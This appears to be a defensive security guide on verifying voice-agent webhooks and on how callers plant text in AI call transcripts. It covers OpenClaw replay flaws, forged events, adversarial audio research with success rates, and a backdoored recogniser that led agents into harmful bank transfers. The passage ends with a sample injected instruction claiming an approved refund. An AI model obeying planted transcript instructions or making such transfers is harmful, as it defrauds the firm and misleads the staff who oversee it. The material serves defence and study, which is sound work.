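The voice-call plugin keeps a record of recent webhooks so that it can ignore copies. To recognise a copy, it needs something that stays the same each time the message arrives. OpenClaw has fixed at least five flaws that let an old message pass as a new one.

Two of the flaws were in how the plugin recognised duplicate Twilio events. It gave an event a new random ID each time it parsed it, so a second copy could never match the first, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-32053* (2026). It also used the `i-twilio-idempotency-token` header to recognise copies, but Twilio's signature doesn't cover this header, according to GitLab's *GHSA-gcj7-r3hg-m7w6* (2026). An attacker could change only the header and the signature would still be valid.

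Plivo has two versions of its signature, and the plugin made a different mistake with each. Version 2 covers a nonce (a value meant for a single request) and the address without its query string (the part after the question mark). The plugin recognised copies by the full address. Mondoo's *GHSA-cg6c-q2hx-69h7* explains that an attacker could therefore resend a request with something harmless added to the query string, and the plugin would treat it as new. Version 3 covers the query string too, but the plugin sorted the query string's parts only when checking the signature, not when looking for copies. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-32065* (2026) describes how an attacker could reorder the parts and trigger the event again.

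The fifth flaw involved Telnyx. The plugin accepted signatures in either Base64 or Base64URL, which are two ways of writing the same bytes as text. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-41351*, it treated a request as a separate one if the signature was converted from one form to the other, which an attacker could do without knowing any key.

In all five cases, the duplicate check relied on something that could change without invalidating the signature. The handler should identify a message only by data that the signature covers, in the same normalised form that it uses to check the signature. The message id in Standard Webhooks qualifies. According to OpenClaw's *Voice call security and interfaces*, when the current plugin recognises a replay, it acknowledges the request but takes no action. If it returned an error instead, the vendor might keep resending the request.

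### Work done before the check

Before version 2026.3.22, OpenClaw's voice-call plugin read each request body into memory before checking the signature, so outsiders could tie up the server with requests it would later reject. This flaw, CVE-2026-35626, threatened the plugin's availability but not the accuracy of the data. GCVE's *OpenClaw is vulnerable to unauthenticated resource exhaustion* (2026) rates it as moderate and describes the possible exhaustion as bounded.

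The plugin now checks the headers first and, if the signature header is missing, refuses the request without reading the body. An attacker can get past this check by inventing a signature, so the plugin also reads at most 64 kilobytes and waits at most five seconds for them, which stops a client from holding a connection open by sending one byte at a time. By default, it handles at most eight unverified requests at once in each group it tracks. OpenClaw added tests for missing signatures, oversized bodies and slow requests.

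The repair firm shouldn't copy the 64-kilobyte limit unchanged. An hour of conversation at 150 words a minute is about 9,000 words, or roughly 50 kilobytes. The vendor's labels and timings could push a genuine webhook over the limit, and the firm would lose the record of the call.

In OpenClaw's Telegram code, the server also read the body before it checked the secret. GitLab's *GHSA-c447-w54g-f55j* (2026) shows that OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.3.13. The voice-call plugin had the same fault until version 2026.3.22.

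### Did separate code cause the failures?

In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) of Texas A&M University looked for common causes among the flaws described in 470 advisories filed between January 31 and April 15, 2026. They classified each flaw by the part of the system where it lay, using ten categories, and by the stages of an attack at which that part is useful, using six. For selected flaws, they also compared the code before and after the fix.

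Of the 470 advisories, 119 fall in the category for adapters, the code that connects OpenClaw to 15 messaging and telephone platforms. The detailed analysis of adapters uses an earlier snapshot, with 190 advisories in all and 35 in this category, so its counts can't be read as shares of the 119. Ten of the 35 concern webhook authentication, on platforms that include Slack, Discord, Matrix, Twilio and Telnyx. Another 13 concern lists of permitted senders, most of which relied on names that users can change, and the other 12 concern leaked credentials or injected content.

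Two advisories can describe the same flaw. OSV's *GHSA-fhvm-j76f-qmjv* (2026) lists the same reporter, the same fixed version and some of the same code changes as GCVE's entry on the missing Telegram secret. They appear to describe one flaw, but one rates it critical and the other high.

Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that the failures recur because programmers wrote each adapter separately. Each adapter followed its own platform's conventions, and no shared library existed for verifying webhooks. They argue that a shared interface, with one set of tests that every adapter had to pass, would have exposed the Telnyx, Telegram and Twilio flaws before release.

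The history of the fixes partly supports them. OpenClaw stopped the Telegram adapter from running without a secret in version 2026.2.1, but the Telnyx code kept accepting unsigned events until 2026.2.14. The late reading of request bodies followed the same pattern. OpenClaw's programmers also moved the Telnyx check into a common helper in *refactor(voice-call): centralize Telnyx webhook verification*, and GCVE's entry on the Telnyx flaw lists stronger tests as part of the same change.

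Other cases don't fit the diagnosis. The function that trusted forwarded headers was already in a file that the Twilio and Plivo code shared, so one mistake affected both. Both Plivo replay flaws were in that file too, and OpenClaw fixed them more than a month after it had centralised the Telnyx check. BlueBubbles had several flaws within a single adapter. A mistake in shared code can expose every platform that uses it, just as one fix can protect them all.

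The platforms also differ more than Suwansathit and colleagues suggest. They summarise the webhook fixes as applying HMAC-SHA256 unconditionally, but that can't be right for all of the platforms, since Telnyx uses Ed25519, Telegram sends a secret token and Twilio's standard signature uses SHA-1. They also describe the fixes as mostly removing bad code, but the fix for forwarded headers added new settings and checks on host names.

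Their proposal for common tests is more convincing than their explanation. The shared file still had a separate verification function for each vendor, and sharing a file didn't guarantee that anyone tested them all the same way. One common test could send every adapter a message with no key configured. Another could send a valid message twice, changing an unsigned detail the second time. Together, these tests would have caught the Telnyx and Telegram failures and most of the replay flaws.

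### How common are missing checks?

The OpenClaw advisories can't show how common missing checks are. They cover only one project, which attracted unusual attention from security researchers, and the voice-call flaws affected only people who had chosen to install and enable the plugin. A reliable estimate would need a sample of handlers from many companies, including handlers that nobody has examined. Even within OpenClaw, the number of advisories doesn't show how many installations were exposed.

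There is even less evidence about code written by AI. A coding agent using the Vapi skill may copy the sample server and leave out the verification function further down the page, which is one way an unchecked handler could spread. Skills.sh lists 976 installs of the skill. Some of those users may never have built a webhook server, and others may have added a check themselves, so the install count doesn't measure how many insecure handlers came from the sample.

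## What a forged webhook can do, and how to limit it

Suppose the repair firm's handler doesn't check signatures and an outsider has found the endpoint's address. Wilson warns in *Guide to Vapi Webhooks* that anyone who learns the address of an endpoint without a credential can post invented events to it. The damage depends on which events the server accepts. So far the example has had only one kind, the report that arrives after a call, but Vapi's *Server events* also lists requests that arrive during a call, some of which need a response.

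### What a forger gains from each event

An end-of-call report from Vapi contains the reason the call ended, the transcript and links to the recording. A forger can invent the whole conversation, including the agent's half. In a forged version of the dishwasher call, the agent could say it checked the account and found two charges. The forger then fills in `account_number` and `refund_request` to match, so both the staff and the nightly agent see a consistent story. If the handler downloads recordings automatically, a forged link could also make the firm's server send requests to internal machines that outsiders can't reach.

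A forged tool request can do harm at once because the server answers it. When the phone agent needs a tool, Vapi sends the server a function name and its arguments, then waits for the result. A forger who sends the same message receives the result directly. If the firm has a tool that looks up accounts by number, the forger can try one number after another and collect names, addresses and repair histories. On a real call, the phone agent might refuse to read these out, but a forged request bypasses the agent. Other tools take actions, such as Vapi's example `sendEmail`, whose arguments are an address and a message. With a tool like that, a forger could send any text to anyone in the firm's name.

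When a call comes in, Vapi sends the server an `assistant-request` event to find out which agent should take it. The reply can include the agent's instructions, its greeting or a phone number for a transfer. A forger who sends this event can read the reply but can't divert a real call, since Vapi acts only on replies to its own requests. In Vapi's sample, the greeting is "Hey Ryan, how are you?" If the repair firm greets callers by name, a forger could submit phone numbers and learn who owns them. A forged `knowledge-base-request` could return passages from the firm's internal documents.

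OpenAI's equivalent event contains a call ID and the headers of the request made over SIP, the protocol that sets up internet phone calls. The server accepts a call by sending its ID back to OpenAI, so a forger gains nothing at that step by inventing an ID. But sample code in Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI in Foundry Models webhooks* copies the caller's number from those headers into a call log, which a forger could fill with calls that never took place. OpenAI's *Webhook Events* tells developers to treat the headers as untrusted even when the event is genuine.

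Status events show only whether a call is ringing, in progress or over, so the harm depends on what the firm does with them. A forged "ended" event might remove a live call from the staff dashboard or trigger a follow-up text message. ElevenLabs also sends an event when an outgoing call fails to connect, with a reason such as "busy" or "no-answer". If the firm redials automatically, forged failure events could make its agent call the same person repeatedly.

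### Why forging is worse than calling in

Someone who forges a webhook can set every field exactly, including the speaker labels and the verdict on the call. A caller has to make a phone call for each attempt and can't be sure how the speech recognition and the extraction model will interpret it. With forged webhooks, a short script could submit thousands of small refund requests in an hour, each for a different account.

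The firm can check a webhook by looking for the call in the vendor's call list and on its bill, because the vendor has no record of a forged call.

### Payloads that carry only an id

Forgers can write text into the firm's database because the webhook contains the text. Most OpenAI events contain only an identifier. Shortened, the body of OpenAI's sample event is:

```
{"type": "response.completed", "data": {"id": "resp_abc123"}}
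```

The handler fetches the response with that id from OpenAI, using the firm's API key. The text arrives over a connection that the firm opened to OpenAI, so a forged notice can't supply any of it. If the forger invents an id, the request fails. It should also fail for an id from another customer's account, because the key gives access only to the firm's own data.

The repair firm can get the same protection when a vendor sends full payloads. With ElevenLabs' post-call webhook, the handler can take only `conversation_id` from the payload and fetch the conversation from the API. The webhook's data has the same format as the API's reply, so the code that reads the fields doesn't have to change.

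Someone who knows a real id can still forge a notice that makes the firm process the same call again or reports a successful job as failed, so the handler should take the status from the fetched record. A flood of forged notices can use up the vendor's request limit and delay genuine calls. The id is also untrusted text, and a handler that pastes it into a web address could fetch something else, so it should check the id's format first. OpenAI publishes the exact pattern for its safety alert ids, which is `alert_` followed by 32 hexadecimal digits.

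Some short payloads also include more than an ID. Google's Gemini webhooks return `user_metadata`, labels that the customer attached to the job. Hookdeck's *Guide to Gemini Webhooks* suggests that a platform serving many companies could store each company's ID there to save a database lookup. If the platform doesn't check signatures, a forger could use that field to file a result under the wrong company. A platform that fetches the content therefore still needs to check signatures.

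The extra request also makes the firm depend on the vendor's API. If the API is down, the firm knows that a call has ended but can't read it. OpenAI has no reason to resend a webhook that the firm has acknowledged, so the firm must save the id first and repeat any failed fetch itself.

Even when the API works, the data may not be ready. In *end-of-call-report event not triggering to webhook*, a thread on Vapi's support forum, a developer was advised to wait for a status event and then keep requesting the call's details until the analysis appeared, and was considering checking every 30 seconds. That delay hardly matters for refunds that an agent drafts at night, but it would matter if staff had to call back immediately. If the firm has told the vendor to delete transcripts as soon as a call ends, there may be nothing to fetch.

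Fetching also requires an API key, which is usually more valuable to a thief than a signing secret. The firm should keep the key on the machine that does the background work, not on the server that faces the internet.

This method suits finished calls better than tool requests, where a caller is waiting on the line. For `assistant-request`, Vapi allows 7.5 seconds for the whole exchange and ends the call if the server takes longer. An extra lookup would use part of that time, so the server relies heavily on the signature or token to verify these requests.

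### Matching events to known calls

The handler can also reject events about calls the firm doesn't recognise. When the firm places a call through the vendor's API, it can save the call's ID and check later events against it. It can't know an incoming call's ID beforehand. An earlier incoming-call event may have supplied the ID, but if the handler didn't verify that event, the forger could have sent both. Looking up the ID through the vendor's API is safer.

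When a tool request arrives, the server can check that the phone call is still in progress and restrict what the tool does. If the firm placed the call, it knows whom it called, so the lookup tool can return that person's account and ignore any other account number in the request.

The firm should also compare its `calls` table with the vendor's call list every night, before the agent drafts refunds. A row without a matching call may be a forgery. A call without a row means a webhook got lost, which can happen without an attack. ElevenLabs queues at most 100 retries for each webhook and drops the rest. It also disables a webhook after ten failures in a row if the last success was more than a week ago.

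### Accepting each event once

Duplicates can also arise without an attacker. ElevenLabs leaves retries off by default. For customers who turn them on, it lists five attempts, the first immediate and the others after delays of 30 seconds, 2 minutes, 8 minutes and 30 minutes. It treats a timeout as a failure, so if the handler saves the dishwasher call but takes too long to respond, ElevenLabs sends an identical payload again. A handler without a duplicate check then adds a second row.

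Older handlers are especially likely to lack a duplicate check. In March 2025, ElevenLabs stated in its documentation that it sent each event only once. A handler from that time could work for years without this check, then start adding extra rows when somebody enables retries.

The handler should be idempotent, meaning that processing an event twice has the same effect as processing it once. For finished calls, the simplest way to do this is to have the database refuse a second row with the same conversation ID. This check still works for the last retry, which arrives about 40 minutes after the first attempt, and for any later copy.

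Wilson recommends recognising duplicates by call ID and event type. This works for end-of-call reports but is too broad for events that occur several times in one call. If the phone agent looks up an account and then the price of a pump, both requests have the same call ID and type, and the handler would discard the second. Vapi gives each tool call its own ID, which is the better key. For status events, the key should include the status.

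If a customer has enabled retries, Vapi may repeat a tool request after a timeout even though the server has already sent the email. The server should save each result under the tool call's ID and return the saved result if the same request arrives again.

The handler should record an ID as processed only after verifying the signature. Otherwise, a forger who learned the ID of a real call could send a false report first, and the handler would reject the genuine one as a duplicate.

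### Separate secrets and rotation

Test servers and developers' laptops usually get less protection than live servers. If the repair firm uses a different secret for each vendor and environment, a thief who steals a secret from a laptop can't use it to forge events on the live server. Vapi lets customers set a separate address and credential for the whole account, a phone number, an agent or a single tool. The firm could give its email tool its own address and secret. A thief with the secret for call reports then couldn't use it to send email, as long as the reports address rejects tool requests.

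When the firm replaces a secret, which engineers call rotation, the old and new secrets both have to work for a while. The handler can drop the old secret once no more messages signed with it, including retries, can arrive. Gemini can keep a replaced secret valid for 24 hours. Microsoft's operation for updating an Azure webhook can't change the secret, so a customer would probably have to create a second webhook and delete the first after the changeover. While both webhooks exist, each event might arrive twice with different message IDs, and the handler could recognize the duplicates only by the ID of the underlying call or response.

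Rotating a webhook secret on only one side can break the connection, as some customers found after a mistake at GitHub, the code-hosting company. According to HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2026-09* (2026), GitHub included webhook secrets in a header of some deliveries between September 2025 and January 2026. GitHub notified the affected customers in April. CircleCI, which runs automated tests when code changes, warned in *GitHub Webhook Secret Exposure* that following GitHub's instructions would break its connection to GitHub. Customers who had already followed them had secure secrets, but their tests no longer started.

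### When a secret leaks

After a leak, the repair firm should stop the nightly agent and revoke the old secret at once. Gemini offers this option as well as a gradual changeover, which would give the thief another day to use the old secret. The firm may reject some genuine webhooks in the meantime, but it can fetch those calls later through the API.

The firm then has to find any forged rows by comparing every row written since the earliest possible date of the leak with the vendor's call list. For an exposure like GitHub's, that could mean going back seven months. Saved signatures can't identify the forged rows, because the thief's signatures are valid. If the stolen secret also protected tool requests, the firm should check what its server sent in reply and what actions the server took.

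HashiCorp advises customers who run its software themselves to search their proxies, gateways and logging systems for the header and delete the entries that contain it. This prevents further exposure, but the secret still needs replacing because someone may already have copied it.

The signing secret may leak through a company that has nothing to do with the phone calls. OpenAI's and ElevenLabs' sample handlers read the secret from an environment variable, a setting that the hosting platform often stores. In April 2026, the hosting company Vercel disclosed that intruders had got in through Context.ai, an AI tool one of its employees used. The intruders obtained some customers' environment variables. iTnews' *Cloud deployment firm Vercel breached, advises secrets rotation* (2026) lists signing keys among the secrets Vercel told customers to review and replace. Deleting a project wasn't enough,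 according to ITPro's *Everything we know about the Vercel data breach so far*, because the stolen secrets could still give access to live systems.

### When the vendor is compromised

All these measures assume that the vendor is honest and in control of its own systems. An intruder in those systems could send invented calls with valid signatures and add them to the list that the repair firm checks against. Someone who broke into the firm's account with the vendor could also get past these measures by rewriting the description of `refund_request` so that the extraction model reports a refund after every call. The vendor would sign the results as usual.

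In some recent breaches, attackers used similar access to steal data. In November 2026, an intruder took over a 1Password employee's GitHub account and pushed malicious code to the password manager company's backend services, according to Help Net Security's *1Password breached through hijacked employee GitHub account, customer names and emails stolen* (2026). The code downloaded customer records. At a voice vendor, malicious code in the service that prepares webhooks could change a transcript before the vendor signs it.

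Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) describes a breach that spread from a vendor to its customers. Attackers stole the access tokens that connected Drift, a marketing tool, to customers' accounts with Salesforce, Google and others, and used them to take data from those accounts. The tokens were genuine, so checking them couldn't reveal who was using them. In October 2026, attackers broke into Genesys, which supplies call-centre software, and stole data from its customer-relationship and training systems but did not affect its call-centre platforms (Arghire, 2026, *Genesys Hack Exposes Customer Data From Internal Systems*).

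A vendor may not notice an intruder for months. The security company Dragos put unique links and fake credentials into about two million prompts, then watched for anyone using them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reported that this exposed breaches at three companies that run AI models for others, none of which had known. The earliest breach began in mid-July. Planted credentials can reveal copying but not changes to the text. To detect changes, the repair firm could make test calls with a fixed script and compare the stored transcripts with it. This might catch widespread tampering but would probably miss an intruder who altered only a few calls.

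The firm also needs a quick way to disconnect a vendor. Intruders broke into Fireworks AI, which ran models for the note-taking company Notion, and Fireworks notified its partners on the evening of November 2, 2026. The developers at first believed the breach affected only synthetic test data, but Notion still cut the connection the next morning, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*. Fireworks did not warn about real customer records until November 6.

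To detect false calls from a compromised vendor, the firm needs records that the vendor doesn't control. If the firm buys its phone number from a separate telephone company, that company's call log can show whether the call took place. The firm's billing system can show whether it charged twice for the dishwasher repair.

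## How callers put text into a transcript

If the repair firm's handler now makes every check correctly and the vendor is honest, every webhook the handler accepts is genuine, correctly signed and new. An attacker can still choose many of the words in those webhooks.

A speech recogniser receives the caller's voice as a series of numbers called samples, usually after the phone network has compressed it. It predicts the text that best fits the sound, taking into account which words tend to follow one another. The recogniser or a separate formatting step adds capitals and punctuation, and may write spoken numbers as digits.

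*VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of phone agent: a cascade, which chains separate models together, and a speech-to-speech system, which is built around a model that takes in audio directly. An attacker can influence a cascade only through the words its speech recogniser transcribes. In a speech-to-speech system, the sound can affect the language model directly, and the stored transcript often comes from a separate recogniser.

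### Speaking an instruction

The easiest method is to say the words aloud. After complaining about a dishwasher bill, a caller can add a sentence addressed to whoever approves refunds, and the speech recogniser will transcribe it like any other. This takes no technical skill or knowledge of the vendor's software.

Attacking the database by voice is harder. SQL injection usually depends on an exact sequence of symbols, and recognisers mostly add punctuation based on grammar and pauses. If the caller says "semicolon", some products write the mark and others write the word. "Jane at example dot com" may come out as an email address or as five words. The apostrophe in words like "don't" gets through, but it can only break a badly built query, not control it. Independent tests of how phone recognisers format symbols, code and addresses are scarce. The firm can learn more by ringing its own agent,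 dictating a few examples and looking at the new row in `calls`.

Recognition errors also make it harder to get exact text into a transcript. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports a word error rate of 7.45% for clean speech played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded on smartphones. At that rate, if errors were independent, a ten-word string would be transcribed correctly about 46% of the time. One wrong word usually breaks a database command, but an instruction in plain English normally still makes sense, and the caller can repeat it. If the transcript contains "quote" and "semicolon" as words, a language model that reads it later may turn them back into symbols, which matters if that model writes database queries.

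Meyer and colleagues tested whether phone agents obey a prompt injection spoken during the call. They set up eleven versions of a card-services agent for a fictional bank, including ones on Vapi, Retell AI and ElevenLabs, and had simulated callers speak to them. One of the 100 scenarios included an injection in the caller's speech. Each version faced it three times, and the agents behaved safely in all 32 calls that produced a gradable conversation. The test used only one injection scenario, a single language model did the grading, and the researchers' employer runs the test platform. The result is also weak evidence about stored data, because the injected sentence can end up in the transcript that the nightly agent reads later, whether or not the phone agent obeys it.

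Ordinary pressure from callers worked much better on the same agents. The bank's policy required them to offer to freeze a lost card before replacing it. When a caller demanded a replacement without the freeze, the agents handled 1 of 33 calls correctly. When a caller who had failed the identity check tried to find out which detail was wrong, they handled 13 of 33 correctly. An attacker may therefore get a false claim or an improper action into the record without saying anything that looks like an instruction to a machine.

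Simulated callers may also understate what people can do. *Aegis* (2026) gave three people attack goals and ten turns of conversation with voice agents that had full database access. The people got past identity checks more often than synthetic voices did. For other attacks, including planting false data, the results varied with the model. Three people are too few to estimate a success rate.

### Text that bypasses speech recognition

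A call record can include text from SIP headers as well as speech. When a call arrives over SIP, OpenAI removes only the authorization headers from the opening request and passes on the rest with names, values, duplicates and order unchanged. One standard header can include a display name, which the caller's phone system supplies. Callers who run their own calling software can set that name to any text, although phone companies along the route may replace it.

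Typed text, such as a caller name, keeps its punctuation, so it might contain a SQL injection that a caller could hardly speak aloud. The firm can reject a phone number that contains letters or quotation marks, but it can't do the same with names, because real names can contain apostrophes. If a header is repeated, and one part of the firm's software checks the first copy while another part stores the last, the firm may store a value that it never checked.

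Variables set at the start of a call can also put typed text into the agent's half of the transcript, as with Angelo's name in the ElevenLabs example. If the firm's website lets people type to the agent as well as talk, their messages can put exact symbols into the transcript too.

Text from tool results, such as the pump's entry in the supplier's catalogue, also reaches the transcript without recognition errors. When the agent reads a result aloud, the vendor already has the words as text, because one model wrote them before another spoke them. Sharma (2026), in *Voice Agent Prompt Injection Testing*, a guide from the voice-testing company Hamming, adds customer notes and summaries of earlier calls to the texts that might contain instructions.

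There is little independent evidence about how often attackers use these fields. OpenAI's warning not to trust the headers confirms that such attacks are possible, but OpenAI gives no measurements. Hamming sells tests for voice agents, so its list is useful for deciding what to check but isn't evidence that such attacks are common.

### Instructions hidden in sound

An attacker can also make audio that sounds to a person like noise, music or ordinary speech but leads a model to produce words the attacker chose. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in 2023 that an altered sound could plant an instruction in a model's own reply, which then influenced the rest of the conversation. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes that work as a proof of concept on two models, with distortions that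 people could hear.

Many of the later attacks are white-box, meaning that the attacker has a copy of the model and can read its parameters. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, define the attacker's problem, in slightly simplified notation, as:

```
choose audio x to maximise   p(target text | x, prompt)
subject to                   |x| ≤ ε   for every sample
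```

Here `p` is the probability that the model outputs the target text, and `ε` limits how loud the noise can be. A program calculates how a small change to each sample would affect that probability, makes the changes that should raise it, and repeats. After 5,000 rounds against Qwen2-Audio, an open model, Sadasivan and colleagues had produced two-second and four-second noises that made it output phrases such as "Hey Qwen, send money to X" in every trial.

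Chen and colleagues extended the method to 13 models. They disguised the changes as natural echo, and prepared each recording on 100 sample requests so that it would also work with requests the attacker couldn't predict. On new requests, average success ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the attacker's goal. They then sent recordings that had worked on their own copies to commercial models through the companies' APIs. The recordings triggered unauthorised tool use in 58% of attempts on a Microsoft Azure model, and in 65% and 41% of attempts on two Mistral models.

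Those recordings reached the models as files. To test a loudspeaker, Sadasivan and colleagues played their noise on a laptop and recorded it with an iPhone. Their first version never worked. Success rose to 100% after they prepared the noise with random time shifts, missing frequency bands and background noise, so that it would work when played in a real room. But changing the recording's sample rate by a fifth reduced success to zero, and so did compressing it with EnCodec, a neural network for audio. A traditional phone line carries 8,000 samples a second, half the rate they designed the noise for, so this version would probably fail on a call.

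Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026), in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, showed that compression is not a reliable defence. A codec, the program that compresses audio, keeps what matters most to listeners and discards much of the rest, which normally includes an attacker's small changes. Roh and colleagues made their changes inside the internal representation of the sound used by one codec, EnCodec, so that they resembled what codecs keep. While preparing the audio, they also repeatedly passed it through Opus, a codec common in internet calls, at random bitrates.

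One of their scenarios was a bank's voice agent. They started from 50 recordings of routine requests, such as asking for a balance, and counted an attack as successful only if the model's output contained the target text word for word. The table shows success rates in percent. AAC is a codec they didn't use to prepare the audio, and kbps means kilobits per second.

| Model | No compression | Opus, 16 kbps | Opus, 32 kbps | Opus, 64 kbps | Opus, 128 kbps | AAC, 64 kbps |
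|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 82 | 36 | 62 | 76 | 82 | 54 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 88 | 10 | 50 | 80 | 88 | 2 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 44 | 2 | 14 | 40 | 48 | 0 |

Internet calls often use the lower bitrates, where the attack was weakest. Roh and colleagues mention G.711, the standard codec for ordinary phone lines, but did not test it or place any real calls. G.711 can't carry frequencies above 4 kHz, but about 88% of the energy they added lies below that limit, so the attack might still work. A recording prepared for one model didn't work on the other two. The distortion was also considerable. In the tests on Qwen2-Audio, it had about a quarter of the power of the original speech, although the words remained intelligible.

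Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, attacked models without access to their parameters. They mixed a second voice into an honest user's speech and made the added voice hard to notice or understand, for example by speeding it up, distorting it, moving it into ultrasound or translating it into another language. Across ten methods and eleven models, 49% of attacks succeeded on average. A preview version of Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate, 69%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, 27%. Flash-Lite completed only 42% of honest requests without an attack, so its low rate may reflect limited ability more than security.

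Foreign-language instructions succeeded 72% of the time and whispered ones only 6%. In loudspeaker tests, distance weakened the audible instructions less than the ultrasonic ones. A phone line can't carry ultrasound, so ultrasonic instructions would work only if the caller's microphone first converted them to audible frequencies. Liu and colleagues also built a defence that separates overlapping voices and blocks commands from a second speaker. It caused almost no false alarms in street noise but blocked 35% of genuine requests when a recording of a meeting played in the background. A firm whose callers ring from busy homes could lose many genuine requests.

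More loudspeaker evidence comes from research on jailbreaks, in which an attacker tries to make a model break its safety rules. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) reports success rates of 30% to 70% at three metres. In *From Prompt to Perturbation* (2025), attacks from 1.5 metres succeeded 78.5% of the time against a cascade in which Whisper transcribed the audio and passed the text to the language model Qwen2, so transcribing first does not guarantee safety. An attacker can also destroy a transcript without controlling it. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, attack audio from a loudspeaker raised the word error rate from 7.45% to 78.23%.

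Most people who want to attack the repair firm do not need hidden audio, because they can speak the instruction themselves. Hidden audio is useful if staff might listen to the recording, or if the attacker wants to exploit an honest person's call, perhaps through a television in the same room.

### Words that nobody said

Speech recognisers sometimes transcribe speech that never took place, which researchers call hallucination. Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022. *Careless Whisper* (2024), by Koenecke and colleagues, found invented content in about 1% of Whisper's transcriptions, and roughly 38% of those cases included potentially harmful or misleading statements, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). Rates were higher for recordings with long pauses, which also occur in phone calls, for instance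 while a caller looks for an account number.

Later researchers have tested recognisers on audio that contains no speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) defines the hallucination rate as the share of such clips for which the recogniser outputs any text, so a single stray "okay" counts. On this kind of test, Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of inputs, a figure that *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* takes from Barański's group. This rate isn't comparable with the 1%, which came from recordings of people talking.

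The invented text is often a repeated acknowledgement, a filler or a phrase typical of subtitles. If the repair firm's agent asks whether to send a refund to a particular account and the line is silent, an invented "okay" would look like consent. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, found that certain phrases recur, and reduced errors by removing them from finished transcripts. Such a filter could delete the same phrase when a caller really says it.

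A caller can encourage hallucinations by staying silent or playing noise, but these measurements don't show that the caller can choose the words. The measurements also may not apply to the firm's vendor. The phone agents that Meyer and colleagues tested used recognisers from Deepgram, ElevenLabs and others, and independent figures for those products on real phone calls are hard to find.

Models that take in audio directly can report sounds that aren't there. *Audio Hallucination Attacks* (2026) tested models with questions about sounds missing from a recording. Audio Flamingo 3 accepted the false premise 1.9% of the time when it appeared only in text, but 53.4% when it was stated in the audio itself. If a caller to the repair firm mentions a grinding noise from the dishwasher, a model summarising the audio might report that the noise was audible on the call.

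Someone with access to the recogniser, such as a person who tampered with it before the vendor installed it, could deliberately make it add words to a transcript, though an ordinary caller couldn't. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes a recogniser with a backdoor, a hidden change that makes it insert an instruction when a particular person speaks. The researchers passed the altered transcripts to four unmodified AI agents in a simulated bank, and all four made harmful transfers. They counted only transcripts in which the insertion had worked, so the success rate over all calls would be lower.

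### What a transcript leaves out

If the nightly agent drafts a strange refund, staff will want to know what happened on the call. In a cascade, the transcript should be close to what the language model read, so a planted instruction should be visible in it. But the transcript usually omits tone, hesitation and background voices, and it can present an uncertain guess as a clear word. Sharma calls this the "clean transcript trap". The warning is plausible, but the guide doesn't measure how often this happens.

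With a speech-to-speech system, the transcript can look normal even when something else in the audio influenced the model. Staff might see an ordinary question followed by an odd reply or tool call. They would need the recording to find the cause, and even that may not be enough if the attacker disguised the instruction as an echo. A second recogniser might not help either, because an attack prepared for one model may not affect another, so the recogniser would probably transcribe only the ordinary speech.

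Chen and colleagues have a more promising detector, which measures how strongly the model's reply depends on the audio compared with the user's request. It caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct, but it caught only 69% when they weakened the attack to avoid detection. The detector needs access to the model's internal calculations, so the repair firm would have to rely on its vendor to run it.

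The firm can at least keep the evidence. Sharma recommends saving the audio, the interim and final transcripts, the recogniser's confidence scores, the agent's responses and a record of its tool calls. If the vendor deletes recordings on a schedule, the firm should first copy the audio of any call that contains a refund request.

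## How planted text changes summaries and extracted fields

When the dishwasher call ends, the vendor's model reads the transcript, writes a summary, and extracts the account number and the refund request. Busy staff will often read those and skip the transcript. If a caller can get the model to write something wrong, the error goes into the `calls` table and looks like the firm's own record of what happened.

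### Why a model follows text it was only meant to read

Before extraction, the vendor's software joins the field descriptions and the transcript into a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. The language model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete. Everything in the sequence can affect the result. The model responds to the description of `refund_request` because it was trained to follow instructions, but a sentence in the transcript that reads like an instruction can have the same effect. Most models use special markers to separate the parts of a prompt, but these markers are also tokens, and they work only because the model was trained to recognize them.

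At first, people mostly thought of prompt injection as something a user did to a chatbot directly. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker leaves instructions in material that a model later reads for somebody else. They demonstrated it on Bing's chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 and could read the page open in a user's browser. Text on the page influenced the model even when the user couldn't see it. The dangers they listed included "arbitrarily wrong summaries" of documents and emails, which people might believe because models write confidently. They also pointed out that the attack takes less skill and money than earlier attacks on machine learning.

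Language models have no equivalent of parameterised queries, so David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a program that can be tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who has less. The extraction model fits this description because its output goes straight into the `calls` table, which a caller can't write to.

Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, such as by making it check what the requester is allowed to do. David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable", so some risk will remain whatever products a firm buys. If the firm can't tolerate that risk, a model may be the wrong tool. The argument is a good reason to doubt any vendor who promises to stop prompt injection, but it doesn't establish how large the remaining risk is. That risk could in principle become very small as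 training improves.

### An approved refund that nobody approved

After complaining about the double charge, the caller tells the note-taking software to record that the billing department has approved an $80 refund. The phone agent may ignore this and reply that somebody will look into the charge. The transcript then contains the complaint, the planted sentence and the agent's reply.

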